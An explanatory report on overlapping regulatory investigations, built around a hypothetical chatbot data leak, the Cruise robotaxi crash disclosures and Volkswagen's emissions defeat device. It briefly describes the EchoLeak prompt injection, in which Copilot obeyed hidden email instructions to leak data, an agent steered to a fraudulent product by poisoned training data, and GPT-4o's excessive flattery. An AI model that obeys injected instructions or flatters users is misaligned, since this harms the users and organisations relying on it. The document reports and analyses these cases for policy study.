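# When several regulators investigate the same AI incident

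## Why one AI failure can draw several investigators

When an AI system harms people, several public authorities may have the legal power to investigate the company that built it. Legislators write separate laws for separate kinds of harm, such as a broken privacy promise, a misled investor or a dangerous product, and most regulators answer for one country or one state. A single software failure can cause all of those harms in many countries at once. When two or more authorities have the legal power to act on the same conduct, lawyers call it concurrent jurisdiction. If those authorities run separate inquiries into the same firm and the same facts at the same time, the inquiries are called parallel investigations. Earlier examples from outside AI include the US and European investigations into Volkswagen's emissions software and Facebook's dealings with Cambridge Analytica.

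People disagree about whether overlapping investigations help. Defenders expect several investigators to catch what one would miss. Critics expect duplicated demands, long delays, firms choosing their regulator and firms no longer putting things in writing. Whether the overlap helps depends in large part on who holds the evidence.

### The authorities that could act on one leak

In a hypothetical case, an American company runs a chatbot with a memory feature, and people in the United States, Britain and the European Union confide in it about illness, debt and divorce. After an update, the chatbot starts including details from some users' conversations in its answers to others. Journalists then learn that the company has also been selling conversation data to advertisers, although its privacy notice promised never to do so. An internal test had caught the leak four months before the update,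 and in the meantime the company had told investors that its safeguards were sound.

The obvious first investigator in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. It can act against "deceptive" and "unfair" practices, both defined in a memo on its powers (FTC, 2025). A deceptive practice involves a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. The broken advertising promise fits that definition closely. An unfair practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The leak would probably have to meet this harder test, and the company's lawyers would contest every part of it. To gather evidence, the agency can issue a civil investigative demand, a binding order to hand over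 documents, testify or answer written questions before any lawsuit begins. Its power to punish is more limited. It can ask a court for an injunction, but civil penalties mostly follow the breach of an earlier order or a formal rule, so a first offender may face many obligations but no fine.

State attorneys general fill part of that gap. Each is the chief legal officer of a US state and can investigate and sue under that state's consumer protection law. Many of those laws allow penalties for a first violation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what firms tell investors, would focus less on the leak than on whether the reassurance was materially misleading, given what the test had found.

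In the European Union, national data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They can act without finding a deceived consumer if the company processed personal data without a legal basis or failed to secure it. Article 58 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lets each authority demand any information it requires, enter premises and get access to data-processing equipment. The authority can then order erasure, impose a fine, or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. A ban may worry a chatbot company most, since it can close a national market at once. If the company has its main EU establishment in one member state, that state's regulator becomes the lead authority and handles the case on behalf of the others. Britain has its own version of the GDPR and its own regulator, so the company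 would face a separate case there.

The EU's AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, is the newest regulator. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave it exclusive competence over AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology law, dates the new powers to 2 August 2026. The AI Office receives serious incident reports from these providers. It has all the powers of a market surveillance authority and may inspect remotely or on site, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Its exclusive competence removes most other supervisors under the AI Act but does not change the role of the privacy authorities. Many of the Act's duties have not started yet. Those for stand-alone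 high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, and a general chatbot may never count as high-risk.

Small changes in the facts would bring in other investigators. Leaked intimate pictures could interest an online-safety regulator such as Britain's Ofcom. The same software in a car or a toy would interest a product-safety agency, which looks for dangerous defects and can press for a recall. Prosecutors get involved when somebody lies to an investigator or destroys records.

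Nobody designed this arrangement as a whole. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives several explanations for the overlap in the United States. Congressional committees want the agencies they oversee to share in every new power. Lawmakers who disagree about policy split authority between two agencies as a compromise. Some deliberately spread power to draw on different expertise or to make it harder for an industry to capture its regulator. Much of the overlap is accidental, as one Congress adds new duties to older ones. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, attributes the overlap mainly to the committees and thinks Congress seldom deliberates about the merits of duplication. Once overlap exists, agencies and committees defend it, which is one reason Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies would eliminate it.

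### The developer holds most of the evidence

All these authorities would want the same internal test report. The FTC would use it to show that the harm was foreseeable, the Securities and Exchange Commission to show what managers knew, and a privacy authority to show that security was inadequate. The report is on the company's servers, along with the logs, staff messages and model.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which three investigating parties have different evidence. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI agent, which begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The supplier has the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) and training data, and traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The advice firm has logs and prompts, and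 reaches a medium-confidence explanation. The regulator starts with the agent's reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but it cannot tell whether the model or the inputs caused it, and it learns that the supplier has since updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has evaluated their method across real investigations, but the reasoning behind the example is sound. The exact text a model was processing when it failed usually disappears after the request unless someone logged it. Weights and training data last, often explain the most, and stay with the developer.

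Outside investigators can use a civil investigative demand or an Article 58 order to obtain the logs and the test report, but only if those records still exist and the investigators think to ask for them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need: activity logs that include the model's written reasoning, system documentation with a record of changes for each version, and details of any tools the system used. It also reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies, and that approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. A regulator who first hears of the leak six weeks later may therefore find the ordinary conversations gone. To prevent such losses, a regulator can send a preservation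 demand, a formal notice telling a firm not to destroy records that may become evidence. Several investigators can do better than one here, because the first to act may save the records for all of them.

Ezell and colleagues also describe EchoLeak, a real flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after outside researchers reported it, but the public advisories left out the details that would explain why the model obeyed the instructions. Ezell and colleagues write that developers have "poor incentives" to share some of their findings. Sometimes even the developer does not know why a model misbehaved. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its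 own, may have combined badly.

Investigators can get evidence without going through the developer. Users save transcripts, business customers keep their own logs, former employees talk, and independent researchers test the product. An investigator who finds one of these sources may have evidence that the company's file lacks.

### What several searchers add

The classic defence of duplication in government comes from the political scientist Martin Landau. Landau (1969), in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, begins with a pilot who made a safe emergency landing despite a rudder problem by using the aircraft's other features. He argues that a commercial airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system", and that public administration should learn from it. In a later passage, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's blog post on defence procurement, *DoD’s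 attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau writes that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected", because nobody would have a second result to compare with the first. He therefore wanted competing efforts to run simultaneously and separately.

Suppose that a company is hiding a fact and that any one agency has a 40% chance of finding it. If three agencies search independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 78%.

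Having several investigators reduces the risk of missing a fact only if their investigations can fail independently. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) shows how badly engineers have gone wrong by assuming that kind of independence. In 1982 a Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because it had flown through volcanic ash. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because both had to process a number too large for them to handle. Relying on the same company documents can create the same problem for regulators. If three agencies read the same file and the company left a fact out, all three will miss it.

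The 40% combines two probabilities, the chance that the fact is in the file and the chance that one agency notices it there. Whether a shared file removes the gain depends on the size of each.

| Situation | Fact is in the file | One agency notices it | One agency succeeds | At least one of three succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | – | – | 40% | 78% |
| Shared file, fact easy to overlook | 80% | 50% | 40% | 70% |
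| Shared file, mixed case | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Shared file, fact obvious if present | 40% | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The percentages are made up, but the pattern is general. Extra readers help a great deal when the company has handed over two million pages with the answer on one of them, but they are nearly useless if it never handed over that page. Parallel investigations therefore add most when each authority has its own source, or when its legal mandate leads it to demand documents the others had no reason to request. For example, the securities regulator asks for board minutes, while the privacy regulator asks for server configurations.

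An agency's 40% chance of success also depends on how hard its officials decide to look. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, builds a game-theoretic model in which a principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies choose their policy or their effort. Duplication can help the principal when the agencies' preferences differ from its own. It helps less when even one agency has preferences close to the principal's, and several agencies may then do worse than one, because an agency that cares about the result can free-ride on another's work. In the example above, three agencies together are less likely to succeed than a single diligent one if each agency's chance of success falls from 40% to under about 16%. Freeman and Rossi cite a legal scholar, Jason Marisam, who argues that abdication is the most common result when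 legislators give two agencies the same job.

However, an attorney general gets more credit for winning a settlement than for waiting for the FTC to act. This should lead authorities to race each other more often than to hold back, at least in cases that make the news. A technical failure that gets no press seems more likely to be neglected. *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (Stephenson, 2011) describes a trade-off between using information well once officials have it and giving them reasons to gather it. If sharing rules require every authority to give its findings to all the others, each has less reason to investigate.

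Freeman and Rossi accept the overlap and want to manage it. They avoid the word "redundancy", which suggests literal duplication, and prefer "shared regulatory space", a term the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) later took up in a recommendation to federal agencies. In their example of useful overlap, a Coast Guard inspection of an oil rig may catch a safety violation even if the offshore-drilling regulator fails to enforce its standards. They recommend consultation between agencies, written agreements and joint rulemaking, which they think can lower costs for government and firms while keeping the benefits of competition.

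Their proposal is in tension with Landau's, because a second investigation checks the first only while the two remain separate. It also depends on a President who can push federal agencies to work together, and no one has that power over a Californian attorney general, an Irish privacy regulator and the European Commission. Downer warns that an engineered system with backups needs a mechanism to manage them, and that this mechanism can become a single point of failure. Similarly, a lead authority that stalls may hold up the other regulators.

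### Four effects and their traces in the public record

The theories suggest that overlapping investigations have four effects: better fact-finding, delay, forum shopping, and companies withholding information to protect themselves. Evidence of each should appear in complaints, orders, court filings and company disclosures, though some of it will be much easier to interpret than the rest.

Better fact-finding is the easiest benefit of multiple investigations to recognize. An important fact appears first in one authority's document, and the other authorities either lacked it or had been told something different. The evidence is strongest when only one authority could reach the source, or when a later inquiry corrects an earlier one. Five orders that repeat the same facts from the same company documents are weak evidence, and so is the total of the fines.

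Dates are a less reliable measure of delay than they seem. FTC investigations are generally non-public, and the agency may confirm one after the firm has disclosed it, so the official record can begin months after the investigation did. Hard cases also attract more authorities and take longer regardless, so a slow multi-agency case does not show that the overlap caused the delay. Better evidence would be an authority that paused because another was active, a firm that got an extension by citing its other inquiries, or a regulator that finished quickly while its peers waited for a lead authority.

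Forum shopping is when a firm arranges its affairs, or an authority or complainant chooses a venue, to get a more favourable decision-maker. A firm might move its European headquarters or change which subsidiary signs its user contracts shortly before or after an inquiry opens. Complainants might all file with one unusually active regulator. Motive is hard to establish because companies also settle in Dublin for tax reasons, so timing and internal documents matter more than where a company is based.

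Defensive opacity, where a firm records or discloses less because what it tells one authority may be used by another, is the hardest to detect because it shows up as missing documents. The FTC can share confidential material with other enforcement agencies, including foreign ones in consumer protection matters, subject to confidentiality assurances, so a frank account of the leak written for one regulator may reach several. If the company's lawyers prepared the account, showing it to a regulator may also waive privilege, which keeps lawyer–client material confidential, and private plaintiffs could then ask for it. A cautious general counsel might tell the engineers to discuss the next failure by telephone. Firms also hide things when only one regulator is investigating, so a refusal to produce documents does not by itself show that overlapping investigations are the cause. Stronger signs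 are that a firm gives one authority what it withholds from another, cites a second proceeding as its reason for silence, or starts to file thinner incident reports after an earlier one was shared.

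## Cruise's 2023 robotaxi crash: one accident, five agencies

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The taxi braked hard, ran over the woman and stopped. It then drove towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman suffered life-threatening injuries and later reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM, according to the news syndicator ArcaMax.

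Cruise's software caused the second movement. Cruise explained in a January 2024 statement that the software had classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. Hardly anyone disputes this account. The investigations that followed were mostly about what Cruise had told each authority about those 20 feet, and when.

Three regulators had power over Cruise's cars that night. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued the permits to test driverless cars and to run them commercially. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issued the permits to carry passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, could investigate defects and required written reports of certain crashes. The San Francisco City Attorney described the two state agencies as having "overlapping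 jurisdiction" (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Their decisions had already conflicted in August 2023, when the CPUC voted to let Cruise charge for rides in San Francisco at all hours and, a week later, the DMV ordered the company to halve its fleet of 300 cars while it investigated earlier incidents (CalMatters, 2023). After the October crash, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also opened inquiries, bringing the number of agencies to five.

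### What Cruise knew by morning

The fullest account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired on 25 October to find out what its staff had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the firm's report with the CPUC on 25 January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

On the first night, Cruise's staff had only a 14-second clip of the crash, which left out the dragging. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped, and his photos reached an internal database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, an engineer and Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted a message in the crash's 77-person chat channel. He had worked out from technical data that the car had probably moved one or two car lengths with the woman trapped beneath it. Staff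 discussed the dragging on a 6 a.m. crisis call that more than 100 people joined. At 6:28 staff received a link to the complete recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, and at 6:45 senior leaders discussed the dragging again. Quinn Emanuel concluded that more than 100 employees, including some of those who gave the briefings, had heard about the dragging before the company briefed any official that day.

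The company's leaders were preoccupied with the press. Early news stories had blamed the robotaxi alone, and one executive wrote that Cruise was "under siege". Cruise's press staff had been telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. When the leadership team learned that this was wrong, it decided not to correct it, and press staff kept repeating it well into the afternoon. The head of communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

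Cruise planned to give officials more than it gave the press. Staff would play them the full recording, let "the video speak for itself", and answer any questions, but they did not plan to mention the dragging unless asked.

Quinn Emanuel's report has serious limits, several of which the firm acknowledged. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators, so it has witnesses from only one side where accounts of a meeting differ. In December 2023, with its driverless business halted, Cruise announced that it would cut 24% of its staff. Some of the contractors who had been at the scene then declined to talk to the lawyers, and others never replied. Two remote operators who had noticed the car's behaviour that night also gave no interview, although a colleague's notes record one saying that you could "see and hear the bumps". An agency that acts quickly and severely may therefore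 lose some of the facts it wants, because a shrinking firm loses influence over the people who were there.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, observed in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported none of GM's, although GM had pressed Cruise to make its one written correction. He also objected to the heavy redactions in the technical analysis attached to the report, where Cruise had blacked out even the number of cameras on the car. The report is most credible where it hurts the firm's clients, as it often does, and less so in its finding that nobody set out to mislead a regulator.

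### The briefings of 3 October

On the day after the crash, Cruise held four meetings with officials and made one important phone call. Wood played the crash video in all four meetings. The first was with the mayor's transport adviser. According to a Cruise executive, she noticed that the car moved again but asked nothing about the woman underneath.

NHTSA's meeting began at 10:30 a.m. The agency had asked in writing beforehand for the video and an account of how the car behaved after the impact. On a preparatory call, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case anyone raised it, but nobody at the meeting did. Wood's home computer kept losing its connection, and the video froze or went blank. Two participants recalled that he also paused it at the moment of impact to take questions and never restarted it. Another company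 lawyer wrote to a colleague afterwards that the video had "cut out before the vehicle started moving again" and that he expected questions once NHTSA saw the rest. The agency sent an upload link as the meeting ended, and Cruise sent the complete recording at 1:40 p.m.

The DMV's meeting followed at 11:30 a.m., with California Highway Patrol officers also on the call. The two sides disagree about what appeared on the screen, but agree that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. Two of them recalled a reference to a "minimal risk condition", the regulatory term for the safe stop that a driverless car must make when something goes wrong. A listener who knew the term might have guessed that the car had pulled over, but not that a woman was under it at the time.

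At about 12:30 p.m. a Cruise employee called an analyst at the CPUC with talking points that left out the second movement. He says he offered to show her the video and she declined. She stated in a sworn declaration that he made no such offer. His version has some support, because Quinn Emanuel found a comment from 10 October, written before any dispute with the CPUC began, in which a Cruise executive said the company had offered to show the video.

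The last meeting, at 3:30 p.m., was with San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department. Some senior staff had worried about showing the video to the transport agency, which they saw as an opponent that might leak it. Cruise showed it anyway, and this time the connection held. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. The officials asked for up to half a dozen replays, and when one asked whether they were really watching the car move with the woman underneath, Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present were watching the complete recording for the first time, and one of them compared seeing the car start again to a "jolt of lightning".

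People with working video could see what had happened without any explanation, which supports Cruise's claim that its plan was honest. But that does not excuse Cruise's staff for not going back to NHTSA and the DMV to describe the dragging. They already knew that NHTSA's video had failed and that nobody at the DMV had asked about the dragging.

### Three written reports to NHTSA

NHTSA's Standing General Order, a 2021 rule for cars with automated driving systems, also requires a company to report certain crashes within one calendar day and update the report on the tenth day. If the company has received materially new information, it must file another update, which Quinn Emanuel calls the 30-day report, by the fifteenth of the following month. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement with Cruise, quotes the form's instruction to describe "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" in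 the narrative section.

Cruise left the drafting of its one-day report to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. He sent his draft to three colleagues, including the lawyer who had called the second movement the biggest issue a few hours earlier and the lawyer who had noticed the video cutting out. They changed some of the wording, including "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but none of them raised the dragging. The paralegal filed the report without any mention of it at 2:37 p.m., less than an hour after Cruise had sent NHTSA the recording that showed the dragging.

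For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues in a chat whether there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, meaning no news of her medical condition. The paralegal thought the reply covered the incident too and told NHTSA that there were no updates. (Quinn Emanuel dates the filing to 10 October and NHTSA dates it to 11 October.) Only the third report, on 3 November, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward. GM had urged Cruise to add this, and Cruise's chief legal officer ordered it even though one of his own lawyers thought it was enough to include it in a recall notice the company was preparing.

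Some employees argued that the form covered only the collision. Quinn Emanuel disagreed, and the form's wording gives little support to the employees' reading. After the suspension, the lawyer who had reported the broken video drafted an explanation for staff, writing that Cruise had shown NHTSA the full video at the meeting. Cruise did not use the draft.

The DMV had no comparable report. It had a crash form with a narrative section, but Cruise read the rules as requiring that form only for cars operating under a testing permit, and this car was operating under a commercial one. In the first days, the DMV depended on a video call for what it knew about the crash.

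### How the DMV learned of the dragging

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In the *Order of Suspension* (2023), the department's deputy director wrote that the footage officials saw on 3 October had ended with the car's first stop, that Cruise had not disclosed any further movement, and that the department had learned of it only "via discussion with another government agency". A DMV spokesperson told CalMatters that this agency was NHTSA.

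This looks like the kind of discovery that defenders of overlapping investigations hope for. Cruise had given two agencies much the same incomplete account. One of them had also demanded the video, watched it, and told the other about it. The date of that conversation is not public, but it had probably happened by 10 October, when the DMV wrote to Cruise asking for footage from a minute before the impact until police told the company's remote staff to disable the car. An official who believed the car had stopped once and stayed put would have had less reason to ask for so much footage.

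Cruise replied that it had played the DMV the full video several times. Most of the Cruise employees who attended remember it that way, but say the picture froze or went blank. The history in Wood's media player listed only the 45-second file. When Cruise later showed the DMV a different video, an official reportedly objected that it was not the one the department had seen and asked for "the 9 camera view". That fits Cruise's claim that the nine-camera recording was on the screen, but does not show whether the end of it played.

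Other evidence supports the DMV's account. The Highway Patrol, whose officers were on the call, told CalMatters that it agreed with the facts in the suspension order. One Cruise employee who attended shared the DMV's recollection. Cruise's agenda for the meeting linked to a 12-second clip, not the complete recording. The company's forensic examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that someone from the meeting felt relieved afterwards, and one quoted the remark that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video or tried to, but that the officials quite possibly could not see the dragging. It called the argument over which video was played "beside the point" because Cruise never told the officials about the dragging in words.

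Cruise's best argument depends on several agencies being involved. The company gave NHTSA the complete recording within hours and showed it to three city departments the same afternoon. Quinn Emanuel found it implausible that Cruise would give one agency the evidence while hiding it from another, since agencies talk to each other. This is good evidence that nobody planned to hide the dragging from every official, but weaker evidence about Cruise's dealings with the DMV. NHTSA asked for the file in writing the morning after the crash, whereas the DMV did not do so until a week later. Cruise's lawyers and government affairs staff then debated whether to hand over any video, and which one, and let the deadline pass. On 13 October Wood showed the DMV a newly assembled film of about nine minutes from six cameras. It covered the longer period the DMV had specified but lacked the low front views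 that showed the dragging best. The officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day, ten days after NHTSA received it. At a meeting on 16 October a DMV official said that Cruise had "misled" the department.

The DMV could also have learned of the dragging from the press. On 6 October *Forbes* reported that Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, understood the woman to have been dragged 20 feet. Peskin had spoken to the reporter on 4 October, the day after the city's departments watched the video. How he knew is unclear, but the timing suggests that the information came from that meeting. Quinn Emanuel believes the article was the first public report of the dragging, and it appeared four days before the DMV wrote to Cruise. NHTSA's tip probably saved the DMV some time and gave it an official source that had the recording, but the dragging would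 not have stayed secret for long without it. The city officials who had seen the video were not investigating Cruise, yet they may have done as much as NHTSA to make the dragging public.

### How each authority's case ended

| Authority | Basis for acting | First formal step | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Permit rules on safety and misrepresentation | Request for video, 10 October 2023 | Suspension, 24 October 2023 | Loss of driverless testing and commercial permits, with no end date |
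| NHTSA (defect) | Federal vehicle safety law | Investigation, 16 October 2023 | Closed weeks after GM left the robotaxi business | Recall of 950 driving systems, no further action |
| CPUC | Rule against misleading the commission, passenger-carrier law | Data request, 5 October 2023 | Settlement, 20 June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA (crash reports) | Standing General Order | Not public | Consent order, 26 September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
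| Justice Department | False record in a federal investigation | Not public | Agreement, November 2024 | $500,000 and three years of conditions |

The California DMV's suspension harmed Cruise more than any other penalty, though it included no fine. The department suspended Cruise because it had determined that the cars were not safe for the public and found that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), there was "no set time" for a suspension. Cruise could still test in California with a human safety driver, but within days it paused driverless operations in every city where it ran them.

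The CPUC suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers on the same day. A spokesperson told CalMatters that the two agencies had decided separately. But the commission's rules tied Cruise's driverless passenger service to the DMV's permit, so the second suspension added little for that service. Commission officials later wrote that the service had stopped "as a result of" the DMV's decision.

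NHTSA had told Cruise on 12 October that it would open a defect investigation. Cruise's staff prepared to protest that the company had already shared everything and that a formal investigation would be "reputationally harmful". At a meeting the next day, according to Cruise's own notes, an NHTSA official answered that the recording had shown the car starting up again and dragging the pedestrian, which had "a lot of us concerned". NHTSA looked beyond the October crash, listing two crashes that Cruise had reported and two further incidents that the agency had found in videos on public websites. On 2 November, a month after the crash, Cruise submitted a recall notice for 950 driving systems, with a software change that would have kept the car still after the October impact. The recall addressed the physical danger well before any authority had collected a fine.

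The CPUC's case repeated much of the DMV's. On 1 December 2023 it ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face penalties. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) adopted the facts in the DMV's order instead of establishing them again. It also treated a breach of the DMV's reporting rules as a breach of the CPUC's, because the commission requires firms to send it the same reports. The CPUC did have some evidence of its own, from the analyst, who described the phone call of 3 October, and from another employee, who described the data request of 5 October. Cruise answered that request on 19 October, the day it was due, and included the full video, but its written response mentioned only that the car had tried to pull out of the lane. The CPUC had known since 11 October that the DMV was trying to get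 a longer video, but it waited for its own copy, which arrived more than two weeks after NHTSA's and six days after the DMV's.

Cruise offered $75,000 on 5 January 2024 and asked for mediation. An administrative law judge refused a week later, pointing out that Cruise was the only party and would be "negotiating against and with itself" (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024). Cruise later raised its offer to what Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum penalty, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information. *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024) reported that the commission approved the settlement on 20 June. However, the maximum depends on the statute, and the commission's officials had also cited a general provision that allows up to $100,000 per offence and counts each day as a separate offence.

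The CPUC's most useful contribution was making the evidence public. When the judge refused mediation, he ordered Cruise to attach Quinn Emanuel's report to its request for approval of the settlement. Cruise published the report five days before the request was due. It might have done so anyway, but the order left it no choice. Most of what outsiders know about the night of the crash, including the chat messages, the notes from the preparatory call and the paralegal's reports, comes from that document, which Quinn Emanuel had marked as privileged. The suspension also mattered, because Cruise hired the law firm the next day.

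NHTSA settled the case over the crash reports in September 2024. By then the public knew that the first two reports had omitted the dragging. The new information was that Cruise had reviewed its past filings and added details to four more reports, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The settlement requires Cruise to tell NHTSA how many cars it runs and where, which traffic laws they break and how it judges whether they are safe. NHTSA released Cruise only from further civil penalties over its crash reports, so other authorities could still act on the same reports.

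In November 2024, the Justice Department announced a deferred prosecution agreement with Cruise, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company meets their conditions. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office release, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company was charged with giving NHTSA a false record, its one-day report, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility. Prosecutors gave it credit for publishing its internal investigation and for sharing some privileged documents under a limited waiver.

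This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead, though the two do not directly contradict each other. The law firm concentrated on the briefings and described its review as unfinished, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. But nearly all the facts that prosecutors published are in the law firm's report. The prosecutors added a harsher interpretation of those facts and an admission that Cruise's own lawyers had not been asked to obtain. They also credited Cruise with giving them information they could not have got otherwise, and that information may have justified the harsher interpretation.

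NHTSA and the Justice Department together collected $2 million for largely the same omission. Lawyers call it "piling on" when several authorities each impose a full penalty for the same misconduct. The term fits only loosely here, because one penalty was civil and the other criminal, and both were small for a subsidiary of GM. All the fines came to $2,112,500.

The SEC's inquiry is the least visible of the five. In its January 2024 statement, Cruise listed the SEC among the agencies that had opened investigations or inquiries and said it was cooperating with all of them. Neither NHTSA's consent order nor the prosecutors' announcement mentions the SEC's inquiry, so there is no sign that it contributed to either.

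In December 2024 GM decided to stop running robotaxis, and it folded Cruise into its own automated driving department. No authority had ordered it to. Weeks later NHTSA closed the defect investigation without further action, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Closes Safety Investigation of Cruise Robotaxis*. Carscoops reported that the agency noted the recall and GM's decision.

### Delay and guarded disclosure

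The overlap probably did not slow any agency down. The DMV took 22 days to suspend the permits, and NHTSA took two weeks to open its defect investigation. The settlements took eight to thirteen months, but the published documents do not show any authority pausing its work for another. The slower cases mainly concerned penalties for conduct that Quinn Emanuel had already described in January 2024, when the cars were off the road.

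There are some signs that Cruise withheld information to protect itself, though none is clear. Its staff hesitated to show the video to a city agency because they feared a leak, and they cited legal concerns when they held it back from the DMV. When the delay with the DMV began on 10 October, Cruise did not yet know that NHTSA would open an investigation, and the only other formal demand was the CPUC's data request, so fear of several investigators at once explains little of that delay. The contractor who photographed the scene had instructions to bring his phone in instead of posting a video to the usual chat channel, and he believed this was to protect the injured woman's privacy.

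Disorganization explains more. None of the five agencies was responsible for establishing the facts for the others, as an air-accident investigator is, so Cruise explained the crash to each one separately. It sent different employees to different meetings, and only Wood attended all four. Staff from the morning meetings did not tell the colleagues about to brief the city what had happened in them. The chief legal officer sat with the DMV's director during the department's briefing and says he left without knowing about the dragging.

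Having several regulators made it easier to check Cruise's claim that it had been open with them. On the day of the suspension, the company wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, including the full video. The CPUC could check this claim against its own records, which showed that the video had arrived on 19 October in response to a formal request. The CPUC added the blog post to its case.

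## Volkswagen's emissions software: regulators in the United States and Europe

Cruise gave its regulators an incomplete account for about a month, while Volkswagen deceived two American regulators for years about the exhaust from its diesel cars. Neither regulator discovered this on its own. Hardly anyone disputes what happened inside the company. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes in 2017, it accepted a detailed statement of facts, attached to the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, and promised not to contradict it in public. But prosecutors and the company's lawyers negotiated the statement for an American criminal case, so it identifies managers only by letter and contains almost nothing about Europe.

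### How the cars recognised a test

American regulators measured a new car's emissions in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published sequence of speeds with the wheels on rollers. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a 2.0-litre diesel for the American market, and managers realised that they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, with a car that enough Americans would buy. So the engineers wrote software that recognised the test sequence and made the car clean its exhaust well enough to pass. On the road the car cleaned its exhaust less, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Such software is a defeat device under American law, and the regulators would not certify a car that had one.

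The idea for the software came from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that Audi's function existed only to cheat the emissions test and could "absolutely not be used" in its existing form in the American car. Other engineers objected that autumn. In November a manager told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

By 2012 parts were failing in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They showed two managers a document explaining this, and each manager told them to destroy it. The engineers then made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test, partly by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen later installed this version in customers' cars during maintenance and told regulators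 that the update was an improvement.

Audi cheated differently in its 3.0-litre engine. On the road, the car injected less of the urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides. Audi could then fit a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot.

### Road tests, then eighteen months of questions

To sell these cars throughout the United States, Volkswagen needed approval from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and, for California, from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). From model year 2009 both agencies approved cars with the software, relying on the manufacturer's applications and on a test that the software could recognise. They also shared some work, with CARB checking the cars' on-board diagnostic systems and manufacturers including its conclusion in their applications to the EPA. The second review added little because Volkswagen had kept what the software did out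 of the applications that both agencies read.

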